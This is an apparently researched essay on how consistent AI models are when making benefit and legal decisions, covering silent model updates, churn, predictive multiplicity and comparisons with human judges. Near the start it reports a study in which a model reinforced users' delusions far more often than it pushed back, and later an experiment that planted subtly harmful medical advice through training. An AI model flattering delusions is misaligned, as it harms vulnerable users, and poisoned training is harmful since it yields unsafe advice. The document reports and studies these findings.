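*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) reports a large change in the behaviour of the model behind the alias gpt-5-chat-latest. A language model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas in 14 conversations of 20 turns each, and GPT-5 graded the replies. In August 2025, gpt-5-chat-latest showed roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing delusions, as helpful behaviour, such as pushing back. In October, helpful behaviour outweighed harmful behaviour by a similar factor. Another alias, chatgpt-4o-latest, scored about the same in both months, which makes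 it less likely that the change came from a difference in how the researchers ran the tests.

OpenAI intends these aliases to change, and this change was an improvement. But test results for the model from August would have been badly out of date two months later.

The evidence that a model can change under a pinned name is weaker. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes an experiment on how a grader model influences AI agents that adapt to its verdicts. With a pinned version of GPT-4o as the grader, all eight runs in May 2026 showed an influence, but in all eight June runs the influence was exactly zero. The paper calls a silent update the only plausible explanation, but a fault in the experiment's own software could also produce eight exact zeros.

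*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. The paper suggests that the infrastructure had changed, but ordinary variation between runs could also explain a single failure. The label changes that Suzuki found between two days on Gemini 3.8 Flash are harder to explain this way, because the labels had not varied within either day. OpenAI's image fix is the clearest case of a change, because the company announced it.

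### Detecting a change from outside

Chauvin and colleagues developed a cheap way to monitor a model for changes without access to its weights. They send it the single letter "x" and ask for one token in reply. Some services also return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the leading candidates for that token. Almost any change to the weights shifts these numbers slightly, so the prompt need not relate to the change.

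The numbers also fluctuate between identical requests, because of batching and differences in hardware. A monitor therefore has to collect several readings from each period and compare their averages:

S = (1/k) × Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the average log probabilities of token i in the two periods, and k is the number of tokens. To test whether S is larger than chance would produce, the monitor pools all the readings, then repeatedly splits them at random into two groups and recalculates S. If only one random split in 1,000 gives an S as large as the original, something has probably changed.

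In tests on five small models, this method could often detect a single step of extra training. Chauvin and colleagues estimate that hourly checks would cost 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two other methods.

They then monitored 189 endpoints, each a model as offered by one company, for more than four months in 2025 and flagged 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected models with downloadable weights, which users might expect to be more stable. None affected OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The researchers could not confirm the changes. They had asked four of the companies about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply and two would not give details, though one of those, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

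An alarm like this does not show what changed or whether any decision would change. The method also works only with services that return log probabilities. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra does not return them, and only 23 percent of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many AI services, did.

Kaplan's method instead compares a model's behaviour on the same questions before and after a change. It first compares the model with itself to measure how much its answers differ by chance. To test the method, Kaplan deliberately changed two small models by training them on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. One of them, Qwen3.5-9B, seemed unaffected with reasoning on, even when three-quarters of the advice was harmful, but with reasoning off its answers grew steadily worse as the harmful share rose. An office that tested an update only with reasoning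 on could therefore miss a change that appears when someone turns the reasoning down to save money.

### When a more accurate model changes the decision

To learn how an update affects claimants, the office has to run the same files through both versions and compare the decisions. Prediction churn is the flip rate for a change of version: the share of cases that the two versions decide differently. *RADE* (2026) applies this measure to systems that can answer a request, decline it, pass it to a person or authorise an action. It notes that churn is not necessarily a fault, because an update may improve outcomes, but that someone should inspect the requests whose decisions changed.

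Suppose an update raises a model's accuracy from 90 to 92 percent on 1,000 yes-or-no decisions. The old model gets 100 wrong and the new one gets 80 wrong. The number of decisions that change depends on how many of those errors the two models share.

| Errors the models share | Files that go from wrong to right | Files that go from right to wrong | Churn |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 80 of the new model's errors | 20 | 0 | 2% |
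| 8, as expected if errors are independent | 92 | 72 | 16.4% |
| None | 100 | 80 | 18% |

The supplier can truthfully advertise the same two-point improvement in every row, but in the last row 80 people get a wrong decision where the old model would have given the right one. Two versions of a model will usually get some of the same files wrong, so the real number of these new errors will probably fall between the first two rows.

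As with rewording, the figure means little unless the office also knows how often the old version gives a different decision when run again on identical input.

### Training a new version to keep the old one's correct answers

Developers can reduce churn during training. Normally, training penalises a model for differing from the correct answers. In a method called distillation, the developer adds a penalty for differing from the old model:

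total penalty = error on the correct answers + λ × difference from the old model

The number λ sets how much the old model counts. At zero, this is ordinary training, while a very large λ produces a near copy of the old model, including its mistakes. To avoid this, the developer can apply the extra penalty only, or mainly, to cases that the old model got right. Gagan Bansal and colleagues used this kind of penalty in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019). They were concerned that new errors after an update would undermine what people had learned about when to trust the model. Sijie Yan and colleagues gave extra weight to the old model's correct answers in *Positive-Congruent Training* (2021), a study of image classifiers.

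These methods can reduce accuracy. Suppose that on 1,000 files, ordinary retraining gives 92 percent accuracy and turns 80 correct decisions into wrong ones, while the gentler method gives 91.5 percent and turns only 10. With the gentler method, the office would make five fewer correct decisions overall but spare 70 people a new error. Many offices would accept that, especially if claimants had already planned around the old decisions.

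The developer also needs to know which of the old answers were right. For a benefit claim, the only available record may be an official's decision, and officials disagree. Customers of a commercial language model usually cannot retrain it and have to rely on the supplier to limit churn. In *MUSCLE* (2024), Jessica Echterhoff and colleagues showed that the approach can work for language models. They trained a small add-on that cut by up to 40 percent the number of answers that changed from right to wrong.

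### Equally good models that disagree

Churn can occur even when a developer retrains a model on the same data and gets the same accuracy. Many models may fit a set of past cases about equally well and still decide some people's cases differently. Charles Marx, Flavio Calmon and Berk Ustun call this predictive multiplicity and define two measures of it in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2020).

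They start with the most accurate model they can find, *h₀*, and collect every model of the same type whose error rate is at most ε higher. Ambiguity is the share of people for whom at least one model in this set disagrees with *h₀*. Discrepancy is the largest share of people on whom any single model in the set disagrees with *h₀*:

ambiguity = (1/n) × Σᵢ maxₕ 1[*h(xᵢ)* ≠ *h₀(xᵢ)*]

discrepancy = maxₕ (1/n) × Σᵢ 1[*h(xᵢ)* ≠ *h₀(xᵢ)*]

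The expression in square brackets is 1 when the two models disagree about person i, and 0 when they agree. Suppose there are ten claimants and three rival models. One disagrees with *h₀* about claimants 1 and 2, another about 3 and 4, and the last about 1 and 5. Discrepancy is the largest share of decisions that would change if the office switched to one of these models. Each rival changes two decisions, so discrepancy is 20 percent. Ambiguity is the share of claimants whose result depends on which model the office happened to choose. Claimants 1 to 5 would each get a different decision from at least one rival, so ambiguity is 50 percent.

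Marx and colleagues applied the measures to models that used data on people arrested in Florida to predict who would be arrested again. Among models within one percentage point of the best accuracy, discrepancy was over 17 percent and ambiguity was 44 percent. The models were simple and linear, much like the benefit office's points formula, so another formula about as accurate as the office's might have refused a person whom the office's formula approves.

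These measures look for the most extreme disagreement among all acceptable models, including ones that no developer would ever have produced. A. Feder Cooper and colleagues, in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2024), instead measured how much ordinary retraining changes decisions. They trained many models of the same kind, each on a different random sample from the same data, and asked how often two of them would agree about a given person. If *B₀* models refuse the person and *B₁* approve, out of *B* in total, then

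self-consistency = 1 − 2*B₀B₁* / (*B*(*B* − 1))

If all 101 models agree about a person, self-consistency is 1. If they split 51 to 50, it is about 0.5, and the decision is as arbitrary as a coin toss, even though each model always gives the same answer for that person. Cooper and colleagues found both cases in standard datasets. They proposed letting a group of models vote, and giving no decision when self-consistency is too low. They also found that, after accounting for this arbitrariness, predictions on most datasets used to study unfairness between groups were close to fair, even without any method for making models fairer.

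Language models have the same problem. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (2024), Juan Felipe Gomez and colleagues trained language models to detect toxic posts. Models with similar accuracy classified the same posts differently, even when they differed only in the random numbers used in training. Emily Black, Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas argue in *Model Multiplicity* (2022) that such differences can also be useful, because when many models are equally accurate, a developer can pick one that treats groups more fairly.

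### How the question put to labellers changes the model

Developers can also make a model harsher or more lenient before training begins, through how they ask people to label the examples. Scientific American's *Algorithms Are Making Important Decisions. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* describes a study of this effect by Aparna Balagopalan, Marzyeh Ghassemi and others, published in *Science Advances* in 2023. The researchers trained pairs of models to apply the same rule, such as an office dress code or a school's standards for meals.

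To train one model, researchers asked people only to describe what was in each photograph, for example whether it showed a short skirt, and then marked the photograph as a violation if the description matched something the dress code prohibited. To train the other model, they asked people to read the dress code and say whether the outfit broke it. The model trained on descriptions was more likely to find violations. People labelling comments from an online forum were also more likely to say that a comment was negative about race or religion than that it broke the forum's rule against such comments.

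The researchers suggest that people are more cautious when their answer could harm someone. People who judge violations directly can also allow for borderline cases, which a simple list of facts leaves out. Both models could be perfectly repeatable, and both developers could say their model applies the dress code. If a benefit office's supplier switched from asking labellers "can this person stand for ten minutes?" to asking "does this person qualify?", the next version might approve more people even though the law had not changed. The report does not include the size of the effect, so it is hard to say how many decisions would be affected.

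### Whether a model should stay the same

Defenders of updates can reply that people and laws change too. Officials retire, and their replacements may be stricter. If parliament decides that a claimant must have had a condition for three years instead of two, the right decision for the former warehouse worker changes even though the evidence is the same. A frozen model would keep applying the old rule and making errors that its developer already knew how to fix. In the delusion tests, a frozen model would have kept the worse behaviour of August 2025. Ali Alkhatib, a researcher quoted by Scientific American, similarly says that models that learn from past records "fundamentally don't imagine a different future".

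The reply shows that a model should sometimes change, but it does not justify every changed decision. When parliament changes a rule, the office can tell the claimant what changed, when and why. But if retraining turns a grant into a refusal on the same evidence and under the same law, the office may have no reason to give except that the new model produced a different result. A stricter official can cause the same kind of unexplained change, but only in the files that official handles, whereas a new model affects every claimant from the day the office switches to it.

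An office can, however, check a new model much more thoroughly than a new official. Before switching, it can run last year's files through both versions and have officials read every file on which the decisions differ. With a churn of 6 percent, they would read 60 files in every 1,000. If accuracy rose from 90 to 92 percent, 40 of those 60 decisions went from wrong to right and 20 from right to wrong, and the officials would have to work out which decisions had improved.

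## Models and human judges compared on the same cases

The case for handing decisions to a model depends on how its consistency compares with that of human officials, so both must be measured on the same cases. A model that changes its decision on 5 percent of files when an office resubmits them would still be an improvement on officials who change theirs on 20 percent. Several groups of researchers have given people and models the same legal questions, and the models usually varied less. The best contrary evidence comes from 500 hard appeals, on which three models sometimes ruled for one party and then, given exactly the same text, for the other.

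### Two experiments with federal judges

In 2016 the legal scholars Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn published an experiment in which 31 American federal judges decided a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. The case had four versions. The defendant seemed either sympathetic or unsympathetic, and the lower court's decision either agreed with precedent (earlier rulings on the same point) or departed from it. By the letter of the law, precedent should affect the outcome and the defendant's character should not.

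Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, repeated the experiment with GPT-4o. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, but sympathy did not. Law students had shown a similar pattern in the same experiment, while judges had responded to sympathy rather than precedent. Posner and Saran's *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* summarizes the study and describes attempts to make the model decide more like a judge. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and also told it outright to consider sympathy. Even when GPT-4o acknowledged the sympathetic facts, it dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

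This experiment tests whether a legally irrelevant fact changes decisions, which is different from measuring noise. If sympathy swayed every judge equally, two judges who read the same version would still agree. The 31 judges were also split among four versions, and about eight judges per version is too few for a good estimate of how much judges differ on the same version.

Posner and Saran's second study, *Silicon Formalism*, repeated with AI models an experiment that Spamann and Daniel Klerman had run with 61 federal judges. Each judge was asked to imagine sitting in Wyoming or South Dakota and decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law governed a lawsuit over a car accident. One of the states where the judges imagined sitting settles such questions with a fixed rule, and the other uses a standard that leaves more room for judgment. GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time in both states'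 versions of the case, while the judges did so 52 percent of the time. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also made no errors, though some other models did.

Each judge decided only once, so the score can't be used to separate random error from a consistent preference for the wrong answer. If Kansas law were correct in half the versions, a judge who always applied it would be wrong half the time, as often as a coin flip, without being noisy. The sample is also small. About 32 of the 61 judges followed the law, which gives a margin of error of roughly 13 percentage points, though even the top of that range is far below 100 percent.

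The judges' score may also understate their ability. Posner and Saran count every departure from the law as an error, but acknowledge that a judge applying a flexible standard may be using discretion the law allows. In a real case, a judge could also ask a law clerk to research a technical question like this one. And the original experiment may have been in GPT-5's training data.

None of this casts much doubt on the model's consistency. GPT-5 answered this question correctly every time, so it also gave the same answer every time. But the question had one correct answer, like those on the LSAT.

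### How widely people and models spread

*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, on cases in which following the rules could conflict with doing justice in the particular circumstances. Its six experiments covered about 50,000 decisions. The models showed far less noise than the people.

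The models' decisions depended heavily on their instructions, though. Models told to follow the law largely ignored justice, and those told to decide by justice disregarded the rules, whereas people balanced the two. Asking the models to give reasons or giving them precedents made little difference. Asking them to consider sympathy for the parties or to predict what a judge would do made them somewhat less rigid, although similar prompts had failed in Posner and Saran's first study.

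Suppose two courts use the same model, but one tells it to follow the law and the other tells it to do justice. Each court's decisions would be very uniform, but the two courts would often contradict each other in cases where the law seems unfair. Human judges would disagree more within each court, but the difference in instructions would probably affect their decisions less. The low noise in these experiments therefore depends on everyone giving the model the same instruction.

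Sentencing gives a similar result. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges'. Because nobody knows the correct sentence, the researchers used the judges' average in its place, and every model was closer to that average than the judges were.

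That second finding is less impressive than it sounds, because a model can do well on this test mostly by being consistent and not too far from the judges' average. Suppose that average is seven years and a typical judge is two years away from it. A model that always gives eight years is only one year away, so it counts as more accurate than the typical judge. If the right sentence were five years, the model would still count as more accurate, even though it would be three years too harsh. This can happen because averaging cancels the judges' individual errors but keeps any error they share.

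Consistent models can still be biased. *LLMs as Simulated Jurors*, by Sun, Zappala and colleagues, repeated a 2023 mock-jury experiment on sexual assault cases with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, using factors such as the defendant's race and social status and the number of allegations. NYU Shanghai's *Large Language Models as Jurors* reports that the models showed less random variation than human jurors and were less likely to find defendants guilty, but shared some of the jurors' biases.

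Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) give the most detailed figures on spread in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*. American law often depends on what is "reasonable" without giving a number, so they asked for numbers on 25 questions of this kind, such as how many minutes a traffic stop should take. About 250 people answered in an online survey. Twenty-six models from six developers answered each question 20 times, at a temperature of 1 and without giving any reasoning.

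The table shows five of the questions. Spread here is the median distance of the answers from their own median, so a spread of zero means at least half the answers were identical.

| Question | People: median | People: spread | Models: median | Models: spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a traffic stop (minutes) | 12 | 3 | 15 | 0 |
| Share of a car maker's profits spent on extra safety features (%) | 15 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
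| Chance that a polluting company pollutes again (%) | 50 | 25 | 30 | 10 |
| Wait before a criminal trial (weeks) | 6 | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal (days) | 10 | 8 | 90 | 60 |

The spread of answers differed significantly between people and models on 20 of the 25 questions, usually because the models' answers were closer together. Nearly all the models answered 24 hours when asked how much notice a landlord should give before entering a home. Patel and colleagues say the models treated a flexible standard as a fixed rule. But on at least five questions, the models' answers were more spread out than people's. On immigrant detention, the models' spread was more than seven times as large as people's, and their median was nine times as high.

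These figures combine variation between models with variation in each model's repeated answers. The pooled spread could be the same whether the 26 models each repeated one number for immigrant detention but disagreed with one another, or each gave a different number every time. The difference would matter to a benefit office that uses one model. Some of the human variation may be due to haste, since people took an average of six minutes and 41 seconds over the survey, or at most 16 seconds a question. The paper appeared in September 2026, but all its models date from 2024 and 2025.

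Models can each be consistent and still disagree sharply with one another. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which five models made 158,388 decisions about whether to break a contract when a better opportunity comes along and the other party can be fully compensated. When the person asking was not a lawyer, GPT-5 always advised breaking the contract, while Claude Opus 4.1 did so only 3.9 percent of the time. A firm that used only one of these two models would get steady advice, but a firm that used the other would get the opposite advice nearly every time. Critics of human judges make a similar complaint, that the outcome depends on which judge hears the case.

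### Five hundred appeals that divided the judges

James Shull, a Virginia judge, decided a hard child custody case by tossing a coin, and the state's supreme court removed him from the bench. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) compare language models to Judge Shull because chance affects the models' decisions in difficult cases.

Their questions came from 500 federal appeals court decisions in which a three-judge panel had split two to one. They used o1 to summarise each case in five paragraphs, three for the facts and one for each side's best arguments, and to change the names so that a model would not recognise a case from its training. They put each question to three models 20 times, at temperature zero and with every other available setting chosen to reduce randomness. Each model reasoned at length before naming a winner.

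| Model | Questions on which the winner changed | Chance that two runs disagree | Agreement with the court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.6% | 1–6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 4–23% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.4% | 5–27% | 46.4% |

As in Suzuki's tests, a question counts in the first column of figures if even one of its runs differed from the rest. The chance that two randomly picked runs of such a question disagree is 10 percent if the runs split 19–1, 44 percent if they split 14–6 and 53 percent if they split 10–10. Each range in the table runs from the figure if all of a model's unstable questions split 19–1 to the figure if they all split 10–10. GPT-4o and Gemini had a disproportionate number of questions on which only one or two runs differed, so their true figures are probably nearer the lower end.

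Blair-Stanek and Van Durme also tried o1 on 50 of the questions. Some variation was inevitable because OpenAI fixes o1's temperature at 1. The winner changed on 14 questions (28 percent), probably fewer than for GPT-4o, even though GPT-4o ran at temperature zero.

A legal expert compared pairs of answers in which the same model had reached opposite conclusions and found no unsound legal analysis in any of them. The model had weighed the arguments differently in the two answers. In one case, the ruling depended on whether a restriction on commercial speech went further than necessary, and the models reached different conclusions on that question from run to run.

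The questions were close partly by design, since the researchers told o1 to present both sides' arguments with equal strength and not to hint at who had won. A court has full written arguments and the whole record, and the five paragraphs may have left out some of what decided the case. Such omissions could also explain why the models agreed with one another on 70 to 79 percent of decisions but with the court only about half the time.

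The study also doesn't show that judges are more consistent than models. When a panel splits two to one, two of its three pairs of judges disagree. By that measure the judges disagreed 67 percent of the time, far more than any of the models disagreed with itself. But this comparison is unfair to the judges, because the researchers chose cases on which the judges had disagreed. If they had instead chosen 500 cases on which Gemini split evenly, Gemini would have looked less consistent and the judges more so.

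All these models date from 2024, and their developers have since replaced them. Newer models may be more stable on such questions, as GPT-5 was on the LSAT. But Suzuki found in 2026 that most current deployments still changed some of their labels on identical medical device documents.

### Why both sets of results can be true

The simplest explanation is that the studies used different kinds of questions. Under a clear choice-of-law rule, the correct answer has much stronger support than the alternatives, while a case that divided an appeal court is more likely to have nearly equal support on both sides.

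This explanation fits GPT-5's perfect score and Gemini's changing answers, but it is incomplete, because models were also very consistent on some questions with no clear answer. The law doesn't define how much notice from a landlord is reasonable, yet nearly every model chose 24 hours. Katz and Zamir's cases had no demonstrably correct answer either. In those experiments, the instruction to follow the law or to do justice may have determined the answer before the model considered anything else.

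Whether a model rules consistently seems to depend on how close the case is for that model, as the results on rewording also suggested. Disagreement among judges is a poor guide to this. All 500 appeals had divided a panel, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet ruled the same way 20 times out of 20 on 447 of them. Only 24 cases were unstable for all three models. That is a small part of the total, though more than the 11.5 or so expected if each model's unstable cases had been unrelated to the others'. Two of the 24 were social security cases, the type in the study most similar to the warehouse worker's claim.

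Posner would have humans decide close cases regardless of the models' record. In an April 2026 lecture reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he said of such cases, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." A court that followed this advice would still need a way to identify the cases that are close for the model.

### Sentences that change with an irrelevant fact

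A model can give the same answer to the same case file every time and still treat two similar defendants differently. Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on Trial*, tested this with 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments. They changed one fact at a time that should not affect the sentence, such as the defendant's sex, the defence lawyer's sex or whether the court broadcast the trial online. They then tested 16 models on the resulting 177,100 versions of the case facts, which covered 65 kinds of fact. They left out cases in which the fact could matter legally, as a defendant's occupation may when the charge is taking bribes.

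They call one of their measures inconsistency, but it does not count changes between identical runs. For each kind of fact, it is the share of judgments in which the model's output changes when the fact changes. The overall figure is a weighted average:

inconsistency = Σ (*w* × *p*) / Σ *w*

Here *p* is the share of sentences that changed when one kind of fact changed, and *w* depends on how many cases tested that kind of fact. If changing the defendant's sex altered 200 of 1,000 sentences and changing the level of the court altered 50 of 500, inconsistency would be 250 out of 1,500, or about 17 percent.

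Like the flip rate for rewording, this figure needs a baseline from unchanged files. Each version of a case goes to the model as a separate request, so some sentences might have changed even if the file had not.

Hu and colleagues found inconsistency and bias across the models. Bias here means that a model's sentences moved in a particular direction, for example if it gave women longer terms than men for the same conduct. More inconsistent models tended to be less biased, which can happen when changes in opposite directions cancel out. Newer and larger models were not significantly fairer.

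This result need not contradict Posner and Saran's finding that GPT-4o ignored sympathy. A model can ignore one irrelevant fact in one war crimes case and respond to others elsewhere, and a sentence in months can shift slightly where a choice between two outcomes would not change. Hu and colleagues compared the models' sentences with the real ones, but the real judges had each seen only the original facts. The study therefore cannot show how often those judges would have changed their sentences for a defendant of the other sex, or whether the models were more or less even-handed than the courts.

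### The reliability objection

Some American judges have asked language models what a legal text means. In 2024 Judge Kevin Newsom asked chatbots whether installing an in-ground trampoline was "landscaping" under an insurance policy, although the answer did not decide the case. The appellate lawyer Adam Unikowsky went further, giving Claude whole case files and asking it to write the court's opinion.

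Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, object that nobody has shown these methods to be reliable enough for a court. They re-examined examples published by supporters and report that small changes to the model, its settings or its input could greatly change the output, often by enough to change who would win. They compare a single query to a consumer survey with one respondent and an interviewer who makes up the questions on the spot. A second survey might give a very different answer, even if the first seemed plausible.

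Pruss and Allen (2025) argue in *Against AI Jurisprudence* that finding a word's ordinary meaning with a model still requires discretionary decisions. Supporters hope that the model will replace a judge's personal view of the meaning with evidence of how people use the word. But if the model classifies the trampoline as "landscaping" under one wording of the question and not under another, a judge who picks the wording also picks the answer, perhaps without realising it.

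The objection is strongest against a judge who types one question into a chatbot and quotes the reply. A court could answer much of it by naming the model, the settings and several versions of the question in advance, running each version many times, and publishing all the results. Grimmelmann and colleagues themselves cite trademark surveys, which courts already accept as evidence, as an example of the standard such a method would have to meet.

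Better procedure would not answer their other objection, that the models may be measuring the wrong thing. A survey of cereal buyers could give the same estimate of the sun's temperature every time, but it would still measure only what those buyers believe. The evidence on whether models interpret texts as people do is mixed. Patel and colleagues conclude that the models' answers broadly tracked those of their human participants. Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges?* describes research by a legal scholar named Chen, who sent more than 800,000 queries to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The Harvard law professor Ruth Okediji said this work showed that models do not currently interpret texts as people do.

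Grimmelmann and colleagues accept that human interpretation varies too. An appeal court may well read a policy differently when a better lawyer argues the case. To show that a model is less reliable than a judge, a researcher would have to test both with the same small changes to a case.

### One model against one person

Most of these studies compare one model's answers with those of a group of people, which may overstate the model's consistency. The variation among judges includes lasting differences between them as well as each judge's occasion noise, whereas repeated runs of one model leave out differences between models.

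Suppose the lasting differences between judges amount to 3 years and each judge's occasion noise to 1.5 years. The spread across judges is then √(3² + 1.5²), or about 3.4 years. A model whose sentences vary by 1.5 years from run to run would seem less than half as noisy as the judges as a group, although it varies exactly as much as each judge does from one occasion to another.

To find out whether a model is more repeatable than a person, a researcher has to compare the model's reruns with one person's repeat judgments of the same cases. Posner and Saran's two studies do not do this, and neither does the survey by Patel and colleagues, since each person answered each question once. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme reran the models on the same questions but had no people answer them again. The studies of pathologists and software developers had people repeat their judgments but did not rerun a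 model.

For a benefit office with 200 officials, it may still be right to compare a model with a group. Even a model as erratic as a typical official would stop decisions from depending on which official opens the file. But if each branch chose its own model, the contract experiment suggests that decisions would depend on which model the branch had chosen.

Separate studies are hard to combine, and medicine is an example. When the pathologists rated the same biopsies twice, their two ratings had a correlation of 0.63. In Suzuki's tests, two runs of Claude Opus 5.5 on the same medical device documents gave different labels about 8 percent of the time. These results do not show that the model was steadier, because a correlation cannot be compared with a percentage of changed labels, and the pathologists were examining tissue while the model was checking paperwork.

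A fair medical test would give the pathologists and the model the same biopsies, include some of them twice without saying so, and use the same number of repeats and the same method of counting changed ratings for both. Gemini 1.5 Pro changed the winner on half of the appeals over 20 runs, but two of its runs would have disagreed on at most 27 percent. Only the 27 percent figure can be compared with how often a doctor changes a rating when rating each biopsy twice.

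The time between repeats should also be the same for the model and the human judge. A pathologist needs weeks to forget a biopsy and may learn something in the meantime, whereas a model can be retested a second later with no memory of its first answer. If the pathologist's second rating comes a month later, the model's should too, and it should come from the service the hospital would use. Any change the supplier made during that month would then count against the model, just as a change in the pathologist's habits counts against the pathologist.

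Finally, courts do not rely on single judges for their hardest cases. Suppose each judge has a 70 percent chance of ruling for the first party, independently of the others. Two judges will disagree 42 percent of the time. A majority of three rules for the first party with probability

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

so two such panels will disagree only about 34 percent of the time. A model that rules for the first party in 70 percent of its runs would gain just as much from a vote of three runs, at the cost of two more requests. Comparing a single run with a panel would therefore be unfair to the model, and comparing a vote of 20 runs with a single judge would be unfair to the judge.

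## Whether less variation means less harm

Suppose a benefit office has shown that its model varies less than its officials do on the same files. To conclude that the model does less harm, the office also needs the third premise, that less variation means less error and less injustice. An equation shows how much consistency reduces error and how much bias would cancel that reduction.

### What noise adds to error

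Imagine that officials estimate how many weeks a claimant will be unable to work, and the office later learns the true number. Call the error of one estimate *e* and the average error, which is the bias, *b*. Each error is then the bias plus some deviation *d*:

e = b + d

e² = b² + 2bd + d²

Now average the second line over all the estimates. The deviations average zero, because *b* is the average error, so the middle term disappears. The average of d² is the square of the noise, measured as a standard deviation. This leaves

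mean squared error = bias² + noise²

In Behavioral Scientist's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Kahneman calls this equation "completely trivial" but extremely important, because everyone accepts that bias is a serious problem and the equation counts noise the same way. He suspects that noise is often the larger source of error.

If the officials' estimates are two weeks too high on average, with a noise of five weeks, their mean squared error is 2² + 5² = 29. A model with no noise and a bias of four weeks has a mean squared error of 16, so it is more accurate than the officials despite having twice their bias. With a bias of six weeks, its error is 36 and it is less accurate. The errors are equal when the model's bias is √29, or about 5.4 weeks. An office that has measured only the noise cannot tell whether its model is more accurate than its officials.

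The equation is easy to misapply when a model decides many different cases. Suppose it gives one claimant four weeks too many and another four weeks too few, and repeats both estimates exactly every time. Its average error is zero and it has no noise, yet both estimates are wrong by four weeks. To apply the equation correctly, the office has to square each case's bias before averaging, which here gives 16.

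Squared error can also mislead when the decision is yes or no, because reducing noise helps only if the average judgment is already on the correct side of the threshold, and otherwise hurts. Suppose a claimant's condition deserves 13 points and the office grants the benefit at 12 or more. The officials' scores average 11 and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, so about 31 percent of officials would correctly grant the claim. A model that gives 11 points every time has the same bias and no noise. Its mean squared error is 4, against 8 for the officials, but it always refuses the claimant. If the scores had averaged 12.5, removing the noise would have raised the chance of a correct decision from about 60 percent to 100 percent.

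### Formulas that beat the experts they copy

The best support for the third premise is a finding about clinicians, cited by Kahneman, that an equation fitted to an expert's judgments can predict better than the expert. Goldberg tested this in *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970) with 29 clinical psychologists. Each had read 11 personality test scores for each of 861 psychiatric patients and rated how likely each patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic.

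For each psychologist, Goldberg found the weighted sum of the 11 scores that came closest to that person's ratings. He used the patients' real diagnoses only to test these formulas, not to build them. The typical psychologist's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the typical formula's had 0.31. Of the 29 formulas, 25 were more accurate than the psychologist they were based on. When Goldberg built each formula from a tenth of the cases and tested it on the rest, the formulas were still more accurate in 72 percent of the comparisons.

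A formula cannot reproduce everything in a psychologist's ratings. It leaves out random error, from boredom or distraction, for example, but it may also leave out real insight, such as a telling combination of scores that no weighted sum can capture. Goldberg's figures make it possible to estimate the effect of each. The ratings had an average correlation of 0.77 with the formulas fitted to them. If the formulas had left out only random error, the psychologists' correlation with the diagnoses would have been about 0.31 × 0.77 = 0.24. It was higher, so the formulas must have left out some insight too. By Goldberg's equation, the formulas gained about 0.072 from perfect consistency and lost about 0.046 by discarding insight, for a net gain of just under 0.03.

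This gain is small. Goldberg got a larger one without a formula by averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists, which raised the correlation to 0.35 because many of their individual errors cancelled out. Fitting a formula to that average did not improve it. So people can reduce noise without a machine, though few clinics could pay 29 psychologists to read every file. A simple formula based on real diagnoses reached 0.44, compared with 0.39 for the best psychologist. Most of the available improvement therefore came from weighing the scores better, and only a little from weighing them consistently.

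Formulas can work even with badly chosen weights. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) reported five comparisons in which he and Bernard Corrigan also tried formulas with random weights and equal weights. The table shows the average correlation with the true outcome.

| What the judges predicted | Judges | Formulas fitted to the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
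|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Students' grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later ratings of students by their teachers | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

The random weights did about as well as the weights fitted to the judges, so the judges' sense of how much each fact matters probably wasn't why the fitted formulas succeeded. But only the sizes of the weights were random. Dawes and Corrigan made sure each fact counted in the right direction, so that better test scores, for instance, always raised a student's predicted grade. People had also chosen which facts to include. Dawes concluded that people are good at picking out relevant facts but bad at combining them. In one study he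 describes, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. The doctors' overall ratings of severity did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the features they had recorded did.

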